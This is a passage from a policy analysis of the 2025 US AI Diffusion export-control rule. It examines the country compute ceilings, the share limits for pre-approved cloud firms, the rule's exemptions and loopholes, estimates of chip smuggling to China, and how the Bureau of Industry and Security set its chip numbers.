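The smallest company in the table could place 1,400 H100s in one Tier 2 country, fewer than the 1,700 that any eligible buyer could receive there each year under the small-order exemption. For a company that owned more than about 714,000 H100-equivalents, the 7% allowance exceeded the country's entire ceiling. If a company doubled its fleet, all its allowances doubled without any decision by BIS.

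In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) argue that the system of pre-approved customers mainly serves the large American cloud companies. The arithmetic supports them. A smaller company from an allied country could get the same authorization, but 7% of its chips might be too few to justify building a data center. The security requirements would also have been a greater burden for it, since guards and audits don't become proportionally cheaper when a site has fewer chips. Still, not all of the largest companies welcomed the arrangement, as Oracle's post shows.

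The share limits also gave companies a reason to build at home. If a UVEU had reached 7% in one country, adding 1,000 H100s in the United States would have allowed it about 75 more in that country. If it had reached 25% across Tier 2, the same 1,000 would have allowed it about 333 more there. A fixed ceiling gives no such incentive, because a new data center in Ohio would not have raised Kenya's cap of 50,000 H100s. The incentive addressed a problem described by Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which is that companies tend to move toward places abroad with cheap power and subsidies.

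Only the 50% limit specifically favored the United States. Under the other two limits, a new data center in Norway raised the total as much as one in Ohio. An American company with 60% of its chips in the United States could have built in Norway to make room for more chips in Malaysia, and a German company could have built entirely in Germany.

The share limits did not cap a country's total computing power. Four UVEUs with a million H100-equivalents each could together have put 280,000 in the same Tier 2 country, more than five times its ceiling. For this reason, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) concluded that Tier 2 countries could get around the ceiling by partnering with vetted cloud companies.

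The limits did cap the share of computing power that UVEUs could put in a Tier 2 country. If each UVEU kept no more than 7% of its computing power in the country, the country held no more than 7% of their combined total, no matter how many UVEUs there were. It could have hosted ever larger data centers for these American and allied companies, but at least 93% of their computing power would always have been elsewhere.

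## What counted against which limit

The country ceiling of about 50,000 H100s covered only chips that reached a Tier 2 country under individual licenses. A country that had reached the ceiling could still have received chips in several other ways, some of them with no limit on quantity. Short descriptions of the rule made the ceiling sound like a limit on a country's total AI computing power. For example, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), introduced Tier 2 as countries "facing strict caps on GPU access" (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI).

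The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used an imaginary "company ABC" on its website to show which limit a chip counts against. As long as the company has no pre-approval, every chip BIS licenses to it counts against the host country's limit. If it becomes a National Validated End User (NVEU), a company authorized to receive chips in one named country, it gets its own limit, and its new chips no longer count against the country's. BIS did not say whether chips the company had already imported under license would still count against the country's limit. If they did, less of that limit would have been left for other buyers.

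### What escaped the ceiling

| Chips | Limit that applied instead |
|---|---|
| Bought by a UVEU | 7% of the company's computing power in the country, and 25% across Tier 2 |
| Bought by an NVEU | The company's own schedule, which rose to about 320,000 H100s in 2027 |
| Small orders | About 1,700 H100s per buyer per year |
| Bought by manufacturers, or stored on the way to a customer | None |
| Gaming cards and other chips not meant for data centers | None |
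| Chips below the top category of control | None |
| Imported before 2025 | None |

Small orders did not count against the national caps, according to the White House fact sheet released with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*.

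The exemption for manufacturers, License Exception ACM (Advanced Compute Manufacturing), was meant to protect supply chains. A factory in Malaysia could have imported 100,000 H100s, built them into servers and shipped the servers to Texas without using any of Malaysia's ceiling. It could not have trained AI models on the chips, and it would have had to keep a record of those entering and leaving each facility. Companies controlled by a foreign government could not use the exemption. Selling the servers to a nearby data center would have required separate authorization, and under an ordinary license the sale would have counted against the ceiling.

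Some gaming cards are powerful enough to fall into the top category of chips. Sellers could ship these cards without a license to any country outside Tier 3 if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centers. Patel and colleagues give Nvidia's RTX 4090 as an example and note that some buyers like such cards for running trained AI models because they offer decent performance for the price. A UVEU that owned these cards would still have had to count them in its shares.

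BIS also counted chips by their location, regardless of where their users were. A Kenyan company renting H100s in Ireland would have used none of Kenya's ceiling. However, companies that bought chips under the Tier 1 exemption had to agree not to rent them to Tier 2 companies for training the most advanced models, unless BIS gave permission.

### One country at the end of 2027

Suppose that three American UVEUs each own a million H100-equivalents and place the full 7% in the same Tier 2 country. Twenty local buyers use the small-order exemption in full every year, and other buyers fill the ceiling. In a second version, the country's government has an agreement with the United States, which doubles the ceiling and allows two companies to become NVEUs. By the end of 2027, the country could have received:

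| Route | H100s without an agreement | H100s with an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licenses | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Three UVEUs, 70,000 each | 210,000 | 210,000 |
| Twenty small buyers, 1,700 a year for three years | 102,000 | 102,000 |
| Two NVEUs, 320,000 each | 0 | 640,000 |
| Total | 362,000 | 1,052,000 |

The ceiling accounts for about 14% of the first total and 10% of the second. The totals are what the rule would have allowed, not forecasts, and few countries would have had the electricity or customers for a million H100s by 2027.

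The White House expected more than 70,000 chips per UVEU, since it described 7% of a company's computing power as "likely amounting to hundreds of thousands of chips". A company would need about 2.9 million chips for 7% to equal 200,000. Three companies of that size would raise the total without an agreement to 752,000 chips.

Each of the twenty small buyers would have to be a separate corporate group, but BIS set no limit on the number of groups. Ten groups buying the maximum for three years would have received 51,000 H100s, more than the country's whole ceiling. In countries covered by the 2023 controls, the drafting gap in the small-order exemption could have made the exemption unavailable and cut the total to 260,000.

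The NVEU figure depends on how to read the requirement for an agreement. In its guidelines for pre-approved companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security made Tier 2 companies eligible to become NVEUs only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement" between their government and the United States. In the section on applications, it said only that assurances "may be sought" before it approved an NVEU. The governments involved also differ. If an Indian company built in Kenya, the arrangement in the guidelines would be with India's government, while the assurances in the section on applications would come from Kenya's.

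Hughes Hubbard interpreted the requirement more broadly and told clients that UVEUs also could not benefit in a country without an arrangement. That would reduce the total without an agreement to 152,000. The text only partly supports this reading. BIS wrote that it might revoke a UVEU's ability to operate in a country if an arrangement ended, but it did not make an arrangement a condition for entering. It could still have imposed one in practice, because it kept the right to set extra conditions when a UVEU moved into a new country.

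The total without an agreement could also have been higher. Companies based in Tier 1 could apply for NVEU status, and the guidelines seem to have required an arrangement only for Tier 2 applicants. One American NVEU would have added up to 320,000 chips, bringing the total to as many as 682,000.

One agreement would not necessarily have brought both benefits in the table. BIS required "assurances" for a higher ceiling and an "arrangement" for NVEUs, and did not explain whether a single document would satisfy both requirements. A country that qualified for NVEUs but got no increase in its ceiling could have received about 1 million H100s.

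### Companies based in one tier and building in another

An Indian company with a data center in Frankfurt could not use the Tier 1 exemption, so it would have needed a license or NVEU status for a large order. Two policies covered its license application. BIS would presume approval for chips going to a Tier 1 country, with no limit on quantity, but it would apply a ceiling to companies headquartered in Tier 2, wherever the chips were going.

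The text does not make clear which policy would have applied to an Indian company's chips in Germany, or which country's ceiling they would have counted against. BIS counted chips by destination, but Germany was not supposed to have a ceiling. Counting them against India's ceiling would have used up India's allowance on chips that never went there. Patel and colleagues concluded that a Tier 2 company would need NVEU status for a large deployment in a Tier 1 country. That would have avoided the problem, but it would have limited the Indian company to about 320,000 H100s in Germany, where a German competitor had no limit.

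An American company without UVEU status would have faced a similar overlap in Kenya, where its licensed chips would presumably have counted against the country's ceiling, as company ABC's did. It is less clear whether BIS would have approved more chips for it once the ceiling was full. The policy of denial covered chips going to Kenya, but the presumption of approval covered companies headquartered in Tier 1, even when they were building elsewhere. In the preamble, BIS said the ceiling applied to buyers headquartered outside Tier 1, which would have exempted the American company. In the legal text, which takes priority, BIS applied the ceiling to destinations as well. The stricter reading better fits the purpose of a country limit, but BIS never resolved the conflict.

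### Separate operators and joint ventures

Often one company owns the chips in a data center and another runs them. The operator needed the same status as the owner, so an American UVEU could not have hired an independent Malaysian company to run its chips in Malaysia under that authorization. The preamble, however, required only that both companies have some form of pre-approval. BIS did not define "operator", so a landlord that supplied the building, power and guards could not be sure whether it counted as one.

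For UVEUs, the chips counted toward the owner's shares. For NVEUs, the owner and operator would each have had an allowance, and BIS did not specify which one the chips would count against. If they counted only against the owner's, one operator could have run 960,000 H100s for three different owners in the same country. If they also counted against the operator's, that operator could have run at most 320,000 there.

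BIS told joint venture partners that would own and operate an NVEU together to file a joint application, which suggests that they would have shared one allowance. But it did not forbid the partners from applying separately for neighboring sites, with an allowance for each.

A UVEU had to count chips owned by its parents and subsidiaries, but BIS did not say what percentage of ownership made a company a subsidiary. If an American cloud company and a Gulf investment fund each owned half of a venture with 100,000 H100s, the American company might have had to count all, half or none of them.

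The venture's own tier could be just as uncertain. Patel and colleagues note that Volvo, though based in Sweden, would count as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns a majority of it. Majority ownership does not clearly determine the tier of a venture owned equally by two parents in different tiers.

### Older chips and resale

BIS did not make clear whether chips installed before 2025 counted toward an NVEU's allowance. The legal text limits an NVEU's "installed base" and does not mention older chips, so the limit could include H100s bought in 2023. But BIS wrote in the preamble that it would count exports toward both company and country allowances from the date the rule took effect, which suggests that older chips would not count.

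An older chip might also have counted toward a country's total when it changed owners, because BIS required a license for transfers within a country as well as for exports. If one Kenyan company had sold 1,000 H100s from 2023 to another under a license in 2026, BIS might have added 15.8 million TPP to Kenya's total, even though the country had gained no chips. The companies could have argued that chips exported before 2025 stayed exempt permanently, but the text is unclear on this.

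Companies waiting for a decision on UVEU or NVEU status faced a related risk, according to Patel and colleagues. If they kept buying chips in early 2025 and BIS then rejected their applications, those purchases could have exceeded their small-order allowance or even the country's ceiling.

Resale within the European Union would have been hard for BIS to track because goods move between member states without routine customs checks. BIS put ten members in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2, and treated each country as a separate destination. A German company that bought chips under the Tier 1 exemption had to agree not to pass them to anyone based or located outside Tier 1 without BIS's authorization. To sell 5,000 H100s to a company in Poland, it would have needed a US license, and the chips would have counted against Poland's ceiling.

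BIS might not have noticed if the German company had skipped this step. There would have been no customs declaration, and BIS appears to have required sellers to send it a buyer's certificate only if the buyer was receiving about 16,000 H100s or more in total. The Polish company might have been able to use the small-order exemption for a resale of up to 1,700 H100s. BIS had ruled out sales through distributors, but did not say whether a company selling its own used chips would count as a distributor.

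## What the limits were meant to prevent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the White House gave several reasons for the AI Diffusion Rule when they announced it, and analysts inferred others from its design. Neither the country ceiling nor the share limits served all of these aims.

| Aim | Who gave it | Effect of the country ceiling | Effect of the share limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop smugglers from moving chips to China through other countries | BIS and the White House | Limited how many chips could leak through a country, but could not detect a leak | Little, though the reports that came with them would have helped |
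| Stop Chinese companies from training advanced models in foreign data centers | The White House | Left local operators with fewer chips to rent out | None, because they covered location and not customers |
| Keep the largest training clusters out of places where theft or misuse was more likely | BIS | Kept ordinary buyers' clusters small | Limited a company's share in a country, but not the size of a cluster |
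| Stop AI development from moving abroad for cheap power and subsidies | The White House in general terms; analysts supplied the reasoning | Held back local competitors, but not American companies | Served this aim directly |
| Gain bargaining power over security and ties to China | BIS in part; analysts saw a broader strategy | Gave governments and companies a reason to negotiate | Little |

### Smuggling to China through other countries

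BIS wrote that the country ceilings would "limit the risk of diversion" but did not explain how. CSIS inferred that because the United States can't police every data center, it meant to reduce the number of surplus chips worldwide that could reach China. A ceiling would limit diversion even if every inspection failed, because smugglers can't take more chips out of a country than it has received.

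How much this matters depends on how many chips smugglers move, and researchers have only partial evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces for smuggled chips and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Among the listings that gave stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

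The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research organization that tracks AI computing power. It combines two calculations:

- On the export side, Epoch AI added up allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered the figure because some allegations could be false and some chips might never have reached China, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had detected. Its median assumption was that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
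- On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypassed these sellers. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each usually moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips. This calculation gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch AI also converted two other estimates to the same unit:

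| Estimate | Years covered | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges overlap, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled Chinese sellers in much the same way as CNAS had. The detection rate is also close to a guess. Still, even the low end of Epoch AI's range is nearly six times a country's ceiling.

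Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged 282,000. The larger involves servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer, which has not been charged. Prosecutors allege that people at the company sold $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company in Southeast Asia that sent most of them on to China. They say servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone.

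The other large case is less certain. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 chips, about 111,000 H100-equivalents, went to China. In November 2026, Malaysia was investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had sent hardware on to other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Singapore had also charged an executive over questionable purchases of 917 servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

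China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap of more than $3 billion, but two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port.

A country cap would have mattered most in cases of this size. Megaspeed's imports alone far exceeded what Malaysia could have received under ordinary licenses in three years. A company without pre-approval could not have bought that many chips for one country, whatever it planned to do with them.

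The prosecutions also show the appeal of a limit that doesn't depend on inspections. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes how people in the Super Micro case allegedly deceived inspectors. In August 2025, the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors say the team saw dummy units because the real servers had already gone to China. That December, a recording allegedly captured a broker and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026, while a Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

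Smugglers could have got around a country's ceiling by spreading their purchases across several countries. Tier 2 had more than 100 countries, so the ceilings together allowed more than 5 million H100s, several times the high end of Epoch AI's estimate. Four of the 12 cases in Epoch AI's tally involved fewer than 1,700 H100-equivalents and could have escaped the ceilings as small orders. A defender of the ceilings could reply that spreading purchases takes more front companies, bank accounts and false certificates, each of which might expose a smuggler.

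Some diversion starts in places that had no compute cap. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that workers at an American warehouse removed Nvidia's markings from equipment and relabeled it with a made-up brand. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan, a Tier 1 member, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 advanced servers had entered China. Nvidia employees were reportedly among those indicted (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*).

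For some routes, the license requirement would have helped more than the ceiling. In a Los Angeles case, shipments left the United States with apparently valid paperwork for Malaysia or Singapore, destinations that did not require a US export license at the time. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the exporter would have had to apply for a license or file a buyer's certificate, so BIS would have learned who was buying. BIS could have required these filings without setting a ceiling.

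The share limits would have done little to prevent these schemes. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are not accused of diverting chips in any of the 12 cases. A large cloud company has good reasons to keep track of its chips, and the reports that BIS required would have helped it spot losses. But those reports would have been just as useful if the company had placed 12% of its chips in Malaysia instead of 7%.

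### Chinese companies using data centers abroad

A Chinese company that can rent chips in another country doesn't need to smuggle them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US officials worried that Chinese institutions were using foreign cloud services or building data centers abroad through shell companies. The White House stated a narrower aim of stopping countries such as China from training advanced AI on chips sold abroad, while still letting them use those chips for ordinary purposes such as banking and telecommunications.

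Chinese companies wanted data center capacity abroad. CSIS, using data from SemiAnalysis, projected that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, would lease 628 megawatts of it in Malaysia by 2027. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that could power roughly 450,000 of them, nine times Malaysia's ceiling. But ByteDance may not have wanted all of this capacity for AI, and a lease for a building doesn't show who owns the chips inside. Because ByteDance is based in China, it would have needed a US license to buy advanced chips for Malaysia, but it could rent them from another owner.

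*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates how many chips are available to rent. It starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services leaves about 16 million. After further subtractions, including capacity set aside for leading American AI developers, about 9 million remain.

That figure covers all the computing power available to rent, not the amount Chinese companies rented. But if they rented 8% of it, they would have had more computing power from the cloud than from smuggling, by Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling. Epoch AI left cloud rentals out of that estimate because US rules generally permitted them when it published in April 2026.

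The country ceiling would have reduced the number of chips that local operators could rent to Chinese customers, but the share limits did not restrict who a company's customers could be. An American company with 7% of its computing power in Malaysia could have rented all of that power to ByteDance without exceeding any share limit. If BIS had made the company move those chips to Virginia, ByteDance could still have rented them there.

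BIS did address rentals elsewhere in the rule. The certificate for the Tier 1 exemption restricted renting out chips to train the most advanced models, including to Chinese customers. BIS also controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that no openly published model was known to have passed. A Chinese company that trained such a model in Malaysia would have needed a license to bring the weights home, and BIS's default would have been to deny it.

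The weight controls had a large gap. BIS exempted published weights to protect the benefits of open research, but the exemption also covered Chinese developers. A company such as DeepSeek, which releases its weights publicly, could have rented chips in Malaysia, trained a model and posted the weights online without needing a license for them.

CNAS's comment on the rule, *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), argued that keeping chips in American or allied data centers would not stop adversaries from training advanced models through the cloud. It recommended keeping the controls on model weights or, if the government dropped them, requiring cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rented very large amounts of computing power.

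One argument for letting Chinese companies rent computing power is that an American cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas the US can't take back a chip in a Shanghai warehouse. That advantage is much smaller if the provider doesn't know who the customer is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a requirement to identify customers, the US government can't know how China is using rented computing power. Neither the ceiling nor the share limits would have supplied this information. BIS first addressed remote access to chips more directly in its November 2026 rule.

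### Large training clusters in risky places

BIS said it wanted companies to build the largest clusters in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse. It reasoned that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters, and that these models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or run mass surveillance. Building the clusters abroad would make it more likely that hostile groups or governments obtained a model or the means to train one. BIS thought some risk remained even when a vetted company built in an allied country.

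BIS also wanted clusters to spread in stages, so that governments and companies would have time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the means to train it became common. A limit on chips could probably do no more than delay that spread, because better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). At that rate, a model that took 400,000 chips to train would take about 50,000 two years later, which equals a country's cap.

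People outside the United States didn't need a cluster nearby to use an advanced model. BIS put no new restrictions on access through apps or APIs, the connections that let other companies' software use a model over the internet, so someone in Riyadh could have kept using an American model running in Virginia. A Saudi company could probably have rented chips in Virginia to train its own model, too. The certificate that restricted such rentals came with exports, so it apparently did not cover chips that an American company bought and kept in the United States.

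The location of a cluster must therefore matter for some reason other than access, possibly because it could make model weights easier to steal. When people use a model through an API, its developer can watch for abuse, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but a thief with the weights can remove the safeguards and keep the model permanently.

The risk of model weights being stolen supports strict security wherever companies keep them, but it is a weak argument for limiting the number of chips in a country. A company that serves customers from a foreign data center generally needs a copy of the weights there, and BIS accepted that American companies might have to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service. Because a thief needs only one copy, a 2,000-chip site that runs a model can expose it just as a 200,000-chip site that trains one can. Hackers may be able to reach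 either site from another continent. BIS's security conditions dealt with this risk, but the country ceiling and the share limits did not.

Location matters more for what the host government can do. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that local law may let a government force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. A government could also seize the chips in a crisis, giving it control of the hardware, which a customer renting chips in Virginia never has. The number of chips matters because a government that seized 200,000 could train a much more capable model than one that seized 20,000.

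The country ceiling would have limited how many chips local companies could hold, and these are the companies a host government can usually influence most. CNAS recommended keeping limits like these for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which it thought could overtake the United States. CNAS did not make the same argument for Kenya or Portugal, although BIS gave them the same ceiling.

The share limits suited this aim less well. A company with 3 million H100-equivalents could have put its whole 7% allowance, or 210,000, in one cluster. The White House described the system as "keeping frontier training at home", but BIS counted chips used for training the same way as chips used to answer customers' questions. A company could have trained its most advanced model in a Tier 2 country and run its chatbot in the United States without exceeding any limit.

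In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the historian Chris Miller asked whether the national security argument was changing as developers used more computing power to run models. If so, Miller suggested, the argument would have more to do with general productivity and less with particular dangerous uses. If running models is as important as training them, a limit on all of a country's chips makes more sense than one aimed at training clusters. But it would also restrict many more harmless uses, so the security case for restricting each chip would be weaker.

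There is little evidence on how likely these dangers are. In August 2026, Brookings was still planning to assess the likelihood and severity of different threats. It concluded only that the risks did not necessarily make foreign data centers unacceptable, and that they depended on who ran the site, what it was used for and where it was. BIS took account of all three in parts of the rule, but its percentage limits for cloud firms were the same for chips in Poland as for chips in Saudi Arabia.

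### AI development moving abroad

The White House said it was essential not to "offshore" AI, but did not explain why companies might move it abroad. BIS wrote that national security required American leadership in AI. It used this partly to argue for building abroad, saying that American developers might need large clusters outside the United States to stay ahead.

CSIS argued that companies would follow cheap power and subsidies, even to countries whose interests differed from US interests. Rhodium Group inferred that BIS wanted to keep the United States at the center of advanced AI training.

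In early 2025, most of this movement had not happened yet. CSIS cited SemiAnalysis data showing that more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was in the United States and more than three-quarters was in Tier 1. The industry as a whole was therefore within the limits, though individual companies could have exceeded them. The share limits would mainly have kept companies from moving too much of their capacity abroad later.

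By August 2026, Brookings described growing pressure to build data centers outside the United States. Some American states were considering bans on new data centers, some counties had already banned them, and in parts of the country a new site could wait years for a power connection. The United States still connected new sites faster than most countries, but Gulf governments could offer both energy and investment money.

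An American company can still own a data center in Abu Dhabi, so the argument that building abroad threatens American leadership depends on what happens afterwards. Data centers are expensive and hard to move, and Brookings warns that a host government could use this to gain influence over the United States in a later dispute. It compares the danger, with some reservations, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the Brookings project, and Google would have been subject to the share limits if it had become a UVEU.

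If a Tier 2 government had threatened to shut down an American company's sites, the 7% limit would have meant that the company had at least 93% of its computing power elsewhere. The limit would also have helped in a war. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, cutting power and causing structural and water damage. The 7% limit would have restricted how much computing power a company could lose to such attacks in any one Tier 2 country, but not in a Tier 1 country.

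The best argument against the 50% limit is that it could have slowed the American companies it was supposed to keep ahead. If a company can't get enough electricity at home, requiring it to match every foreign chip with a domestic one may leave it with fewer chips in total. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that the rule made sense only if the United States also reformed its energy and permitting policies. Defenders could reply that half of a company's chips could still go abroad, and that Tier 1 had plenty of suitable sites. Egan proposes using sites in Australia and the United Kingdom to get around American shortages while keeping advanced training among close allies.

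Training also depends much less on location, Brookings notes, than answering users' questions, which works better on chips close to those users. A limit on training alone could therefore have kept the most sensitive work in the United States with less harm to service for users abroad. It would have been harder to enforce, because a company can switch many of the same chips between the two tasks without moving them.

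The country ceiling hardly affected offshoring by American cloud companies, since UVEUs did not count toward it. It addressed a related danger Egan describes, that countries with money, energy and few regulatory obstacles could build more computing power than the United States. Local companies would have had to stay within the ceiling or accept BIS's conditions for pre-approval. If American companies had built the data centers instead, the share limits would have applied.

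### Bargaining power

BIS wrote that the ceilings would encourage companies to meet its conditions for pre-approval, and it offered larger ceilings to governments that promised to protect the chips. The White House said such agreements would also align other countries' policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

Analysts saw a larger strategy behind the limits. In the RAND paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) described computing power as a "strategic leverage point" for shaping the spread of AI. Rhodium Group inferred that BIS wanted countries to depend on American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. BIS did not state that goal, but several of its conditions would have supported it. For example, companies seeking pre-approval had to submit plans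 for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centers.

G42's agreement to break with Huawei is the main evidence that this kind of bargaining can work. The Carnegie Endowment says the negotiations took months and frustrated most of the people involved. Officials wanted a standard offer that many countries and companies could accept without separate negotiations.

But the United States got those concessions from G42 before any country had a ceiling, using only a license requirement and a willingness to make a buyer wait. The ceiling would have made the offer more predictable by letting a company see in advance what it would gain from pre-approval, but the bargaining power came from the lack of good alternatives to American chips.

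That power also depended on how many chips a country wanted. A country that expected to buy 5,000 H100s had no reason to negotiate over a ceiling of 50,000. The United Arab Emirates wanted so many that even a doubled ceiling would have helped little. Egan notes that the Emirates' May 2025 agreement with the Trump administration included a plan to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times the three-year ceiling in H100s. For the Emirates, the valuable offer in the AI Diffusion Rule would have been pre-approval for companies such as G42. The ceiling would have most influenced countries whose demand fell between these two levels.

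The share limits offered less room for bargaining. Cloud companies had to accept BIS's security conditions to get access to Tier 2, but BIS could have required those conditions without setting any percentages. BIS also didn't describe a way for governments to negotiate a limit above 7%. For example, the rule had no provision for Malaysia to tighten its export controls in return for a larger Microsoft data center.

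Biden administration officials expected this bargaining power to last for some time. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they pointed out that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers abroad with its own advanced chips, and that China was still stockpiling and smuggling Western chips. Critics thought the limits would push buyers toward Chinese suppliers. CSIS also warned that countries might see dependence on the United States as a risk and slowly reduce it.

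Bargaining could also have worked against the effort to stop smuggling. The United States would have allowed a country more chips in return for better security, and doubling the country's ceiling would have doubled the number that could leak from it under ordinary licenses. The exchange would still have reduced smuggling if the new safeguards had cut the share of chips that leaked by more than half. BIS did not say how it would measure that.

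## How the numbers were chosen and how they aged

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described a method for setting the limits on National Validated End Users (NVEUs), the companies pre-approved for one named country. It stated an aim for the country ceiling but no calculation, and it gave no reason for the 50%, 25% and 7% limits on cloud firms.

All the numbers depended on the premise that greater scale in computing power, data and consumer use would probably lead to major AI breakthroughs within a decade, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it in a commentary on the rule's repeal. If that is right, the number of chips a company can connect in one cluster largely determines how advanced its models can be, so a government can hold models back by limiting chips.

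### One year behind the largest clusters

BIS wrote that it based the NVEU limits on "an extensive analysis" of the clusters needed to train the largest models and of how fast those clusters would grow over three years. It set the limits about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, even though an NVEU had to pass the same kind of vetting as a large American cloud company.

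Each limit applied to one company in one country and covered all the chips the company had installed there under the authorization. The limits were supposed to trail the largest clusters by a year, so they roughly indicate BIS's forecasts. For example, a limit of 120,000 H100s in early 2026 implies that BIS expected a leading cluster to have about 120,000 in early 2025.

| Period | NVEU limit, in millions of TPP | NVEU limit, in H100s | Implied forecast for a leading cluster, in H100s |
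|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (Q1) | 633 | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 | 60,000 | 170,000 |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,266 | 80,000 | 220,000 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 270,000 |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 320,000 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 320,000 |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 320,000 |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 320,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | None |

The last column is inferred, since BIS did not include its forecast in the preamble. It is least reliable for 2026, where the implied forecast stays at 320,000 only because BIS kept the NVEU limit flat throughout 2027. BIS can hardly have expected the largest clusters to stop growing for a year, since it wrote in the same document that developers planned to build clusters "many times larger" by the end of the decade. It may have been too unsure about 2027 to commit to raising the limit further.

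### Round numbers of H100s

Dividing any TPP figure in the schedule by 15,825, which is very close to the TPP of one H100, gives a round number of chips. The limit starts at 40,000 chips, rises by 20,000 a quarter until early 2026 and then by 50,000 a quarter until it reaches 320,000. BIS almost certainly chose the chip numbers first and then multiplied them by 15,825, so a figure like 2,690,250,000 TPP is no more exact than "about 170,000 H100s".

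Patel and colleagues calculate a slightly higher TPP for the H100, 15,831, from its advertised 8-bit speed, so they give the country ceiling as 49,901 H100s and the small-order exemption as 1,699. The difference has no practical importance.

BIS seems to have produced its other chip limits in the same way, except that it rounded the results:

| Limit | H100s | H100s × 15,825 | TPP in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
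| Country ceiling | 50,000 | 791,250,000 | 790,000,000 |
| Total at which sellers sent BIS a Tier 1 buyer's certificate | 16,000 | 253,200,000 | 253,000,000 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 26,902,500 | 26,900,000 |
| Small shipments that required a notice to BIS | 200 | 3,165,000 | 3,200,000 |

The White House also described the limits to the public in numbers of chips. Of the four numbers in the table, 1,700 is the odd one out. BIS may have calculated it from something else, since an official who just wanted a small round number would more likely have picked 1,500 or 2,000.

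### What the chips could have trained

BIS wrote that the country ceiling would let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier". One way to test this is to calculate how long 50,000 H100s would take to train a model of a given size:

training time = operations needed ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Patel and colleagues note that the H100 falls more than 25% short of its advertised speed even when it only repeats one simple kind of calculation. A common assumption for a large training run is 40%.

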